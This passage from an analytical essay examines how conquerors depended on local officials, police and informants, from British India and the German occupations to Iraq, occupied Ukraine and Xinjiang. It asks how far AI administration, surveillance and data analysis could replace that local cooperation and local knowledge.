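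Local people had their own reasons to cooperate. The ruler of Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, cooperated with Britain on condition that it lent him troops to use against his Indian enemies, and the first British envoys to his court had to follow Indo-Persian etiquette. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues also describe Ghulam Husain Khan, who offered the British his services in the 1770s although he thought their corruption was draining Bengal of its wealth. They criticise Robinson for concentrating on elites and drawing too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised. They add that when cooperation failed, colonial governments usually tried to enforce it with violence.

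Bührer and colleagues also report the argument that colonial governments lost touch with the people they ruled when they replaced many chiefs with bureaucracies in the late nineteenth century, and that this became one of the main causes of decolonisation. A conqueror who replaced local officials with AI would be taking the same step, although the AI might be much better informed than those bureaucracies were.

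Local allies mattered to the original conquests too. MacDonald argues in *Networks of Domination* that European states did best where they could recruit collaborators and exploit divisions among local elites, and that military might alone does not explain their success. The effects of military strength and local support are hard to separate, because winning battles makes a foreigner a more attractive ally. The political scientists Nexon and Wright define empires by rule through intermediaries, in which the centre makes a different bargain with each group and plays the groups off against one another. A single AI administration that treated everyone alike would lose the advantage of playing groups off against one another, and might give people with little else in common the same complaint.

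### German officials and police in Western Europe

Germany lacked the staff and money to administer Western Europe directly. In France, Belgium and the Netherlands it set up small supervisory administrations and left daily business to the existing civil service, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text on the persecution of the Jews. The table compares the number of people each ruling power sent with the population it ruled. The rows cover different kinds of staff and leave out the army, so the comparison is rough.

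| Country | Staff from the ruling power | Inhabitants for each one |
|---|---|---|
| British India, about 1900 | About 1,000 senior officials | 300,000 |
| Denmark | Roughly 100 German officials | 40,000 |
| France, 1942 | About 7,400 German police | 5,400 |
| Belgium, 1942 | About 1,800 German police | 4,600 |
| Netherlands, 1942 | About 4,700 German police | 1,900 |

The deportation of Jews from France shows how much local officials could do for a conqueror and what happened when they stopped helping. In July 1942 French police arrested almost 13,000 Jews in and around Paris, using names and addresses from French files. Germany had promised the French police more autonomy in return for their help, and the Vichy government had agreed to hand over foreign and stateless Jews. But churchmen protested, the United States put pressure on Vichy, and in early September Pierre Laval, the head of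 government, refused to continue the mass arrests.

The German police chiefs did not force him. They needed France's roughly 100,000 policemen against the resistance, and the German war effort needed French factories. Thirty trains that Germany had set aside for deportations from France that October went unused. Vichy had stopped the large-scale arrests only temporarily, and deportations later resumed.

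In the Netherlands, the German police chief, Hanns Rauter, had already reorganised the Dutch police to answer to him, so no Dutch minister could refuse. When ordinary policemen grew reluctant to make arrests, special units of Dutch Nazis took over. About three-quarters of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter of the 320,000 in France. Police control was only one cause of this difference. EHRI attributes much of the early gap in deportations to the Dutch labour camps, from which Rauter could seize thousands of men at once, along with their families.

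A conqueror could sometimes remove a government and keep its officials. In August 1943 the Danish government refused a German demand to declare a state of emergency. The German commander deposed it and put senior civil servants in charge of the administration, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Denmark under German Occupation*. Germany lost the politicians who had given its rule some appearance of consent, but the ministries stayed open.

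### The experiment at the Vichy line

Occupiers often give local people more authority in places that are already quiet, so it is hard to tell whether local rule reduces resistance. To test this, Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, compared municipalities just either side of the line that divided German-run France from the Vichy zone. They argued that the line's exact path was arbitrary, so these municipalities should have been alike except in who governed them. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They attribute the difference to co-optation: groups given a share of power resisted less, while violent resistance was greater in regions dominated by groups the regime excluded.

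The line's path was less arbitrary than that, because the Germans drew it partly to keep strategic railways in their own zone (Monteiro and Kocher, *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*). The Germans moved troops on these railways, which made the tracks an obvious target. *Lines of Demarcation* (Kocher and Monteiro 2016) therefore compares places with and without a double-track railway. The table gives the average number of acts of sabotage per municipality in four departments, using the earlier study's counts.

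| | German-run zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 1.81 | 2.07 |
| Without one | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The railway makes a far bigger difference than the choice of government, which makes almost none. The original comparison also had few places close to the demarcation line. Ferwerda and Miller had to drop the municipalities that the line crossed, because the records did not show on which side an attack there had taken place. That removed 106 of the 119 municipalities whose centres lay within 2.5 kilometres of the line.

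The critique leaves open whether local rule had an effect. Among the 31 places within five kilometres of the line that had a double-track railway, those on the German side averaged 3.4 acts of sabotage, against 2.3 on the other side, but with so few places chance could easily explain the gap. Because French officials worked on both sides of the line, the study compares closer German supervision with looser supervision. It cannot show what would have happened if Germany had tried to do without French officials.

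Northern Italy allows a similar comparison, because from 1943 Germany governed some border provinces itself and left the rest to Italian Fascists. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) found that the provinces under direct German rule suffered harsher persecution and, after the war, gave more support to radical opposition parties on both the left and the right. The harsher persecution may explain that support better than the nationality of the administrators does.

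### Iraq and occupied Ukraine

In Iraq, the Americans dismissed the intermediaries they had just acquired. Bremer's ban on Ba'ath Party members kept the party's top four ranks out of every public job, and lower-ranking full members out of the top three layers of management in every ministry, hospital and university. Many of those dismissed had joined the party because promotion required it. They included the people who knew how a ministry bought spare parts or paid its staff, and the occupiers had nobody to replace them.

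In April 2004 Bremer said that Iraqis had applied the de-Baathification policy unfairly and that thousands of teachers could return to work. That spring American marines handed Fallujah, a centre of the insurgency, to a brigade led by former officers of Saddam's army. The brigade collapsed within months, and some of its men and weapons ended up with the insurgents. By then the Americans needed intermediaries more than they had in 2003 and had less to offer them.

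Russia has tried to avoid depending on willing locals in the parts of Ukraine it has occupied since 2022. In much of Donetsk and Luhansk it could use the administrations that its proxies had built since 2014. In the south it had to build new ones. Russian soldiers abducted Ivan Fedorov, the elected mayor of Melitopol, and a member of the city council took his place. In Kherson, Moscow recruited a former mayor, Volodymyr Saldo, to head the region, then sent Sergei Yeliseyev, an official from Kaliningrad, to run its government. It also offered Russian teachers extra pay to move to occupied towns. Bombers and gunmen killed several Ukrainians who had taken jobs under the Russians, which raised c, the cost of obeying, for everyone else offered a job.

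The occupiers required residents to have a Russian passport to keep a pension, register property or get full medical care. In March 2025 Russia's interior minister said his officials had issued about 3.5 million passports in the four regions that Moscow claims to have annexed. That month Vladimir Putin ordered Ukrainians without Russian papers to settle their legal status by 10 September or leave. A law he signed in December 2025 allowed the authorities to take homes they considered ownerless, so people who had fled could lose theirs if they did not return to claim them.

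Russia has therefore administered a few million people without winning over most of them. It had advantages that a conqueror of distant countries would lack: many residents speak Russian, Russia is next door, and millions of those most opposed to it had left. Having a Russian passport is also weak evidence of active cooperation, since a diabetic who needs one to get insulin will apply whatever he thinks of Russia.

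### What AI can take over in an administration

Registration may be the easiest government work to automate. In September 2025 Ukraine launched Diia.AI, an assistant in its government services portal that can issue a certificate of income during a chat. It works because Ukraine already had good digital records. Bad records cause mistakes that more computing power can't reveal. In 2025 Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for thousands of families because travel records showed them leaving the country but not coming back. Some had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin. Those parents could phone to complain, but people who fear a conqueror may leave a wrong address uncorrected so that he can't find them.

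Tax collection depends on how much of the economy leaves a trace. French tax officials have used AI to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, and the first trial found about 20,000. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, and the treasury secretary said AI would help make up for the loss. Employers report most American wages to the government's computer systems. A conqueror could take over such a system, as Germany took over French finances, if employers and banks kept reporting truthfully. In a country where people pay in cash, he would still need someone who knew what each shop earned.

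Rationing gives a ruler much more leverage, because hungry people come to him. After the invasion of Iraq, the Americans kept the food ration system that Saddam's government had built. More than 40,000 local agents, many of them shopkeepers, handed out the food, and Iraqi officials later used the ration database to register voters. AI could keep such lists and spot duplicate claims. Since July 2025, India has required facial recognition before pregnant women and mothers of small children can collect certain food rations. Village childcare workers still have to take the photographs, hand over the food and deal with mothers whose faces the software does not recognise. Robots could carry the sacks, but someone would still need the authority to override the software and feed those mothers.

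Courts have been more reluctant to let AI make decisions. Judges in the Chinese city of Shenzhen have used a language model since 2024 to help them review cases and draft documents, but China's Supreme People's Court has ruled that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge. A conqueror could ignore this rule and have AI settle a thousand land disputes in an afternoon. But its judgments would be only as reliable as the testimony, and neighbours who despised the court could agree on a false story or take their dispute to a village elder instead.

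A conqueror would probably need local workers longest for repairs. Software can predict which water pipe will burst, but a crew still has to dig it up. When Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, it kept the Ukrainian staff working under armed guard and pressed them to sign contracts with a Russian operator. In February 2024 it barred those who had refused. The operator then had about 4,500 employees at the plant, where some 11,000 people had worked before the invasion. The reactors had stopped supplying electricity in September 2022, mainly because of the fighting, so the smaller workforce did not have to run them at full power. A conqueror who wanted the electricity would have needed many more of the people who knew the plant.

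Unlike the other tasks, persuasion works only if people listen. In experiments, conversations with chatbots have changed some people's political opinions, and an occupier could hold millions of these at once in any dialect. But the participants in those experiments had agreed to take part and had no reason to think the chatbot belonged to an army that had killed their relatives. Russia still sends teachers to occupied Ukraine, where they can see every day which children repeat the lesson and which stay silent.

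An AI administration could therefore take over much of the office work of government, but it would still depend on local people to supply the facts and do the repairs. Those people would have some leverage, but less than a French prefect had in 1942, because a prefect could refuse on behalf of a whole department and its police. A repair crew or a childcare worker would have to organise with thousands of others to have the same effect.

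### Whether an honest machine would win acceptance

People might prefer an AI administration if the officials it replaced had demanded bribes. This would fit Hechter's argument that foreign rulers can become legitimate if they are fair and effective. Before 2021, many rural Afghans took their disputes to Taliban courts because they considered the government's judges slow and corrupt. This is some evidence that people might also choose a court run by a foreign AI over one that takes bribes, but the Taliban's judges were Afghans who applied a religious law that the villagers already accepted.

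A government can also automate one decision and still have corruption elsewhere. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and promised that it would keep public contracts free of corruption. In December a court put the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged contracts. In a conquered country, the conqueror's own contractors would have similar opportunities for corruption.

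An automated system can be unjust even without corruption. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was much simpler than modern AI, demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It calculated their debts as if they had earned their annual income evenly through the year. Court cases and public criticism forced the government to abandon this method in 2019 and to agree in 2020 to repay the money. A conquered population would need a comparable way to get mistakes corrected, and whoever could overrule the system would become a powerful intermediary.

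Corruption also helped earlier conquerors. A tax collector who kept a share of the revenue, or a chief who gave his nephews the best land, had something to lose if the foreigners left. An honest AI administration would save what they took, but it would leave these former partners with a grievance and a following. If Ferwerda and Miller are right that excluded groups resist more, a ruler who shared power with nobody would face such groups everywhere. In Iraq, some of the officers Bremer dismissed joined the insurgency, and a few later helped plan Islamic State's campaigns.

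## What occupiers did not know, and whether AI could tell them

Local officials gave conquerors knowledge as well as labour. A clerk who had collected a town's taxes for twenty years knew which merchants hid their stock, and a village policeman knew whose son had joined the guerrillas. An occupier who does without such people has to learn these things another way.

### Legibility and local knowledge

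In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott uses the word legibility for what a state gains when it counts, names and maps its subjects. One of his examples comes from the Philippines under Spanish rule. Most Filipinos had no permanent surname until 1849, when the governor ordered them to take one from a printed catalogue. Officials gave each town a few pages to choose from, so in some places nearly every family's name began with the same letter. Permanent surnames allowed clerks to match people they had never met to their tax records.

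Scott contrasts this with practical local knowledge, which he calls by the Greek word *metis*. A captain can cross an ocean with charts and general rules, but at the harbour he hands the ship to a local pilot, who knows that port's currents and sandbars and how they change with the weather. Very little of the pilot's knowledge would help in another port.

*Seeing Like a State* compares state records to abridged maps that show only what interested the officials who made them. In Iraq, the Americans inherited a ration database that listed most of the country's households, but they badly underestimated Ayatollah Sistani.

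### The Dutch population register

A register can be deadly even if its users understand very little about the society it describes. Before the German invasion, Dutch municipalities kept a card for every resident, usually with an address and religion. Jacob Lentz, the official in charge of the system, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, and it became compulsory in 1941. That January the Germans ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Amsterdam's statistical office then drew a map with one dot for every ten Jews, though Scott remarks that officials could have used the same information to feed them.

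When the deportations began in July 1942, the police knew from the register where to find people, which made the arrests much easier. The register does not explain the whole difference between the Dutch and French death rates, since French police had files too. In March 1943 members of the resistance, disguised as policemen, set fire to the Amsterdam registry. They destroyed about 15 percent of its records, and the Germans executed twelve of those involved.

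The register was much less useful against people who had left home. More than 25,000 Jews went into hiding, and the occupiers paid for help finding them. One group of Dutch bounty hunters, the Henneicke Column, initially earned 7.50 guilders for each person it brought in. It handed over at least 8,000 Jews in 1943, many after tips from informers.

### Why insurgents need quiet neighbours

In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) built a theory of insurgency around tips from civilians. They assume that the government has military superiority and can stop almost any attack it knows about, and that some civilians know who the insurgents are. On these assumptions, the insurgents survive only because those civilians stay quiet.

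In simplified form, a community informs when

v + b > n + t

v is the harm that insurgent violence does to the community, b is the value of the services it gets from the government, n is how strongly it prefers the insurgents' rule, and t is the retaliation it expects for informing. Neither side knows n exactly. The insurgents have to keep v low enough that the community does not inform on them. The government can raise b by repairing the water supply, or lower t by making it safer to inform.

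By the end of 2007 the United States had spent at least $29 billion on reconstruction in Iraq, and the districts that received more money generally had more violence. That comparison is misleading if officials spend most where violence is worst. Berman and colleagues therefore studied $2.9 billion that went mainly to small projects chosen by local commanders, and controlled for differences between districts. They found that this spending reduced violence, especially from 2007 onward.

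They also cite Anbar, a mostly Sunni province west of Baghdad, where residents had known for years who the insurgents were. In the spring of 2006 some local leaders began sharing this information with American and Iraqi forces. Violence rose briefly, then fell steadily until the end of 2007. The Americans also paid tribesmen to fight on their side, so tips were probably only part of the reason violence fell.

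### Mobile phones in Iraq

The spread of mobile phones let researchers test whether making it safer to inform reduces violence. A villager could now report a bomb from home instead of meeting a soldier. But insurgents could also use phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs, and they threatened phone companies that were slow to put up masts.

Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, compared attacks near 1,859 new phone towers in the 120 days before and after each began working. Towers that extended coverage to new areas reduced attacks by about 40 percent of their average level. Towers that only added capacity where phones already worked had no such effect, which makes it less likely that attacks fell simply because phone companies built where they expected peace. In a separate comparison of 63 districts, an extra 1.8 towers in a month meant about 10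 percent fewer attacks the next month, but the effect faded after about two months.

American forces also listened to calls and tracked phones, which could explain the fall in attacks without any tips. Shapiro and Weidmann reason that eavesdropping mostly helps an army find insurgent leaders, who work across a whole district, so it should reduce attacks throughout the district and not particularly around the new tower. Attacks fell both near the towers and across districts, and the fall was largest in Sunni areas, where informing was probably most dangerous. This is evidence for tips, but nobody outside the military can check because it keeps the relevant records secret.

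Mobile coverage has had different effects elsewhere. A study of Africa that Shapiro and Weidmann cite found slightly more conflict after coverage arrived, perhaps because many governments there could not act on what people told them. Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks. The Taliban made companies switch off their towers at night so villagers could not call in tips.

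A tower in Iraq cost between $50,000 and $200,000, very little for such a fall in attacks. But if attacks fell mainly because of tips, the towers worked by protecting informants, and an occupier whom nobody wanted to call would have gained much less from them.

### The Human Terrain System

In February 2007 the American army sent a small team that included a social scientist to Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, to advise a brigade about the local population. The brigade's commander credited the team with cutting his combat operations by 60 to 70 percent, according to Newsweek (2013). He also said that the number of districts supporting the Afghan government had risen from 19 to 72 out of 86. Both figures were his own estimates, but they helped persuade the Defense Department to expand the programme, known as the Human Terrain System, before anyone had tested it properly.

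*Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program* (Vanden Brook, 2015) reports that the program grew to 31 teams in Iraq and Afghanistan and cost at least $726 million between 2007 and 2014. A newspaper investigation found fraud and harassment. Many anthropologists thought working for an occupying army violated their professional ethics, which made it harder to recruit people who knew the region.

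In *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, the historian Brian Price (2017) argues that the army should preserve what worked in its human terrain teams. He points to four studies in which commanders credited the teams with reducing the use of force. The teams also kept knowledge of an area when one brigade replaced another. But their mapping software did not work with the army's main intelligence system, and the army restricted or classified almost everything the teams wrote, so Afghan officials could seldom read it.

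Commanders' praise for the teams is weak evidence, because they could not know how their tours would have gone without one. The sociologist Paul Joseph, whom Price cites, concluded that the programme failed because it did not change the war's strategy. A good team could tell a colonel that villagers hated the district judge for taking bribes, but the colonel still had to support the government that employed the judge.

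### Fingerprints in Afghanistan

Biometric enrolment had a simpler purpose, which was to establish who someone was. American soldiers carried handheld scanners that recorded fingerprints, irises and faces, and by 2011 they and their Afghan allies had enrolled more than a million Afghans. That April about 475 prisoners escaped through a tunnel from the main prison in Kandahar. Within days guards had recaptured about 35 and confirmed their identities from their biometric files.

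When the republic fell in August 2021, the Taliban captured some of the biometric scanners and took over the ministries that held Afghan databases. The army and police payroll system had about half a million records, including the names of recruits' fathers and grandfathers and of the elders who had vouched for them. It is unclear how much of this data the Taliban could open. One former commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban scanned his fingerprints and irises while holding him in Kabul. In 2022 German researchers bought an American scanner on eBay for $68 and found the records of 2,632 people on it, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

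As with the Dutch register, whoever captured these records could use them. Anyone a foreign army asks to enrol or inform now has to consider who will hold the data in ten years. In the theory of tips, this raises t, even if the army keeps its promises.

### What AI can already do

AI is already very good at identifying people whose pictures are on file. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces for people on its watchlists and reported only ten false alerts. Israel also uses face recognition in the West Bank. But many of the people an occupier is looking for will not be on a list, and face recognition cannot show what a person has done.

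AI can also translate and summarise far more than a brigade's interpreters could read, though less reliably in languages with little training text. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 correctly answered about 81 percent of the questions on a general-knowledge test in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, against 91 percent in Spanish. That November Meta released a system that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages. It got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 percent of them, but in only about a third of the languages for which it had less than ten hours of recordings. Many insurgents speak such languages, and their everyday conversation is harder to transcribe than slow speech into a microphone.

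Some errors would come from propaganda. Waight, Yang and colleagues put 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to several older AI models, according to Fortune (2026). The models tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favourably when asked in the local language than in English. Their paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), traces this to state media in the training data. An occupier who asked such a model how people had regarded the government he overthrew might get that government's own account.

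AI is also getting better at forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best model it had tested was still less accurate than elite human forecasters on questions about world events, but that the gap was closing. Those questions concern events that newspapers cover, but an occupier wants to know things that nobody writes about in advance, such as which village will hide a rifle next month.

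Motives are even harder to learn, because the evidence for them is mostly what people are willing to say. AI can at least interview many people. In December 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that its Claude model had interviewed 1,250 professionals about their work. A year earlier, researchers at Stanford had built simulations of about a thousand Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves repeated them two weeks later. But these Americans had volunteered, and they did not risk arrest for what they said.

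### Finding a thousand insurgents in a million people

Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 1 million are insurgents, and an AI system flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 990 insurgents and 9,990 innocent people, so only about one person in eleven on its list is an insurgent.

| Insurgents caught | Innocent people flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Insurgents among those flagged |
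|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 999 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Flagging fewer innocent people improves the list far more than catching a few more insurgents does. The last system misses 100 insurgents, but if an army arrested everyone on its list, nine in ten of those arrested would be insurgents.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use similar arithmetic in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* to argue that AI cannot give dictators the control they hope for. A ruler who flags people readily will punish many innocents and make enemies, but flagging fewer people means missing real threats. They accept that AI helps a ruler recognise someone he already suspects, but think it is far less reliable at picking unknown opponents out of a whole population.

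This is right about accuracy, but a ruler can punish many innocent people and still deter the rest, as in the earlier example of AI enforcement. If he punished everyone on the first system's list, p − q would be 0.98. But the anger that wrongful arrests cause could defeat him. If one in ten of these arrests drove a friend or relative to join the insurgents, the insurgency would gain 999 recruits and lose 990 members.

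The example's assumption that the system catches 99 percent of insurgents is also optimistic. Nobody could verify that figure, because the ruler can count only the insurgents he finds. A system trained on captured insurgents learns to recognise people like them, but those who were never caught may have behaved differently.

### When frightened people hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. It can make a hated government look secure to both its subjects and its police. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and even more informers in a country of 16 million, yet the government collapsed within weeks in 1989. Kuran cites a survey from the next year in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

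In the earlier model of resistance, a country where 180,000 moderates are waiting for a safe moment to revolt looks like one where they are content. To predict a revolt, a ruler has to know how many moderates there are, and they have good reason not to tell him.

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025) that more repression leaves less useful information in the data, which makes the AI trained on it worse. He tested this on Chinese censorship by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity (described in Farrell, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, 2023). AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, particularly during political crises, when people began to say things that had rarely appeared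 in its training data. Adding more data of the same kind barely helped.

Yang studied whether software could recognise forbidden posts, which is easier to measure than whether it could foresee a revolt. Censorship might also work well enough despite many mistakes. One reader of Farrell's article objected that the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 without especially good information about what people think. It can miss much private anger and still stay in power as long as angry people cannot organise.

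*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) gives a reason to expect the opposite of Yang's result: surveillance produces data, which improves surveillance AI, which then collects more data. Both effects could occur at once. People can easily lie about their opinions, but disguising their faces or avoiding cameras on the way to a meeting is much harder. Repression therefore degrades a ruler's knowledge of people's opinions more than his knowledge of their movements. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have relied heavily on such records of behaviour.

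Even good records of people's movements may not prevent an uprising. After the protests of 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to enforce its dress code for women. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of people still protested in all 31 provinces in January 2026, that the regime survived by shooting protesters, and that more than 30,000 may have died.

### What better data would change

Independent evidence would help an occupier more than additional records of the same kind. Suppose he checks the 10,980 people on the first list with another test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. Both tests would flag about 980 insurgents and 100 innocent people, so the share of insurgents on the list would rise from 9 percent to 91 percent. But if both tests use the same phone records, they may both flag the taxi driver who calls half the town. A search of his house or a tip from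 someone who knows him would be much better evidence.

Robots could do the search, but the occupier would still need tips from willing neighbours. AI could make tips safer to give, for example by taking anonymous calls in any dialect, and could check them against other evidence to help prevent people from using the police to settle quarrels. It could also preserve what one brigade learned for the next. These improvements would help most in places like Anbar, where many people wanted the insurgents gone. Where almost everyone wants the occupier gone, the occupier would have to rely on tracking movements and purchases and intercepting messages, and people who knew this would leave their phones at home to avoid being tracked.

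Learning what people think would still require some of them to speak freely. Yang found that Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government did not censor, made the censorship model significantly more accurate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that foreign posts are an imperfect substitute, partly because people outside China discuss politics differently. A state that ruled everyone would lack even that source unless it let some of its subjects criticise it freely.

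## Surveillance and mass policing in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, a region in far western China, is the strongest existing evidence that a state can use technology to suppress resistance. In 2020, 11.6 million of its 25.9 million residents were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. The Qing empire conquered the region in the 1750s, and Communist troops took it over in 1949.

Nearly 200 people died in riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in July 2009. In 2014 Uyghur attackers stabbed 31 people to death at a railway station in Kunming, in south-western China, and bombers killed 39 at a market in Urumqi. The government declared a war on terror that year. In August 2016 it put Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet, in charge of the region, and he began recruiting police on a scale unprecedented in China.

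### How the data platform works

The police use a central database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which sends officers the names of people to check. The best account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The group obtained a copy of the phone app officers use to access the platform, and a German security firm reverse-engineered it. They had no password, so they could study the forms that officers fill in but not the central system.

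The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and Wi-Fi sniffers that identify nearby phones. Officers add what they learn on home visits, such as a person's height, blood type, religious practice and bank account. The platform files everything under the person's national identity number.

The system then flags people who use more electricity than usual, buy petrol for someone else's car, stay abroad too long or have a phone that drops off the network. Officers also look for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of suspicious person. Avoiding the front door counts as suspicious, as does having a relative with a new phone number. Many of these flags appear to be simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate", and Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than officials claimed.

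An officer receives each case on his phone. If a case involves unusual electricity use, he questions the household and picks an explanation from a menu that includes new appliances, building work and "no explanation". He then decides whether the police should investigate further. When the platform recognises a wanted person at a checkpoint, it sends officers an instruction to collect information, hold him for questioning or arrest him at once.

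Officers often detained people because of these flags. In one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them for "education and training" and jailed another 706, about two-thirds in all, so an officer's visit did little to protect people who had been flagged by mistake.

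Fear of the system could also make people look guilty. One woman living abroad said that an official phoned her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had her phone number. The frightened mother got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later, the authorities detained the mother and son for buying the card and using it to call the daughter.

The platform made it much easier to punish individuals by restricting their movements. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved about freely for a week after leaving a detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that the list changed every day and that he should avoid public places. An earlier occupier might have needed a curfew on the whole town to keep Alim at home, but the police could restrict him while letting his neighbours go to work.

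People could sometimes fool the guards. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes Vera Zhou, a student at an American university who belonged to a Muslim minority. In 2019, she set off an alarm by scanning her identity card at a mall outside her permitted area. She then remembered her usual method of saying she had forgotten the card and acting like a rich student from the Han majority who could not be bothered with security checks.

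### Police, officials and neighbours

Xinjiang does not publish its police numbers, so *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold 2019; earlier draft excerpted in Zenz 2018) uses official recruitment documents. In Chen's first twelve months in office, the region advertised 100,680 security jobs, 13 times the yearly average for 2009–15. About 86 percent of the new recruits were assistant police, a job that required little education.

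Most of the assistants went to "convenience police stations", small neighbourhood posts placed every 300 to 500 metres in the centres of Urumqi and Kashgar. The region had built or renovated about 7,300 of these stations by March 2017. The assistants patrolled, staffed checkpoints, searched phones and watched camera feeds. In Urumqi, 1,000 people monitored more than 160,000 cameras around the clock. If they worked in three shifts, each person on duty had about 480 cameras to watch.

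Zenz and Leibold estimated that Xinjiang had 112,886 police in 2017. They started from a guess that it had 21,480 in 2007, then assumed that the authorities filled three-quarters of the posts they later advertised and that 3 percent of officers left each year. If the authorities filled only half the posts, the total would fall by more than a quarter. Beijing calls Zenz's work fabricated and has imposed sanctions on him, but the regional authorities themselves published the job adverts used in the estimate.

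The table also includes 70,000 paramilitary police, a figure from a 2013 press report, and the officials whom the government had sent on home visits since 2014.

| Staff counted | Total | Per 1,000 residents | Per 1,000 Uyghurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and assistants | 112,886 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Adding paramilitary police | 182,886 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Adding officials on home visits | 382,886 | 16 | 34 |

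The planners' rule of 20 per 1,000 falls between the two figures in the last row. Those figures are too high for any one time because the officials served in rotation. The per-Uyghur figures are also too high because the police worked throughout the region, and only 35.5 percent of the jobs advertised in 2016–17 were in areas where Uyghurs made up at least 40 percent of the population. However, Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023) notes that the police estimate omits the local government staff who helped the police and the forces of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that settled many Han Chinese in the region.

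Xinjiang evidently still needed many police despite its surveillance cameras. It had 478 police per 100,000 people, slightly more than East Germany's 453 in 1989, though neither figure includes the secret police.

Many of the new police were Uyghurs. They made up 83 percent of those hired in three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture, though that may not be typical. The pay was good for a poor rural area, and some recruits hoped the job would protect them from arrest. Resigning was dangerous. One assistant policeman wrote on a legal advice website that his superior had threatened to send him to a re-education camp if he left. The authorities held their police through fear as well as profit, the motive La Boétie thought tied helpers to a tyrant.

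Under a programme called "Becoming Family", which began in October 2016, officials also regularly stayed in Muslim households, where they asked about religion and relatives abroad and entered the answers in an app. Human Rights Watch found no sign that families could refuse these stays. *The architecture of repression* (Xu, Leibold and Impiombato, 2021) lists another method, "ten-household joint defence", which organised neighbouring families into groups of ten to watch one another.

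### How many people the authorities detained

Outsiders have had to estimate how many people passed through the camps. The usual figure of about a million rests on two early estimates. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a campaign group, asked eight Uyghurs how many people had disappeared from their villages and applied the average to the rural south. Zenz used a leaked table that listed about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties in spring 2018, and added an allowance for places the table left out. Eight villages are a tiny sample, and nobody could confirm that the table was genuine.

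Better evidence emerged in 2022, when Zenz and several news organisations published hacked police files. In Konasheher, a county near Kashgar, the authorities had put more than 12 percent of adults in camps or prisons in 2017 and 2018. At the same rate, more than a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims across Xinjiang would have been detained. Xinjiang's prosecutors reported charging about 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021, and Chinese courts convict nearly everyone they try.

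### Why the government stopped looking only for suspects

Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici accept in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020) that unrest, a harder line on minorities and Chen's appointment all contributed to the 2017 change in policy. But they think Chinese leaders were also reacting to Uyghurs' contacts with militant groups in South-East Asia and the Middle East, which became a practical danger between 2014 and 2016. The leaders came to believe that Muslims in China were more open to recruitment than they had thought.

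Officials described extremism as an infection and re-education as a way to inoculate people against it. Doctors inoculate people who are not ill, so on this reasoning it made sense to detain people who had done nothing. This account of the detentions depends heavily on timing and official language, because most of the leaders' discussions remain secret. But it helps explain why the platform's false alarms caused so little concern, since a government that wants to treat a whole population does not need software that can pick out the militants.

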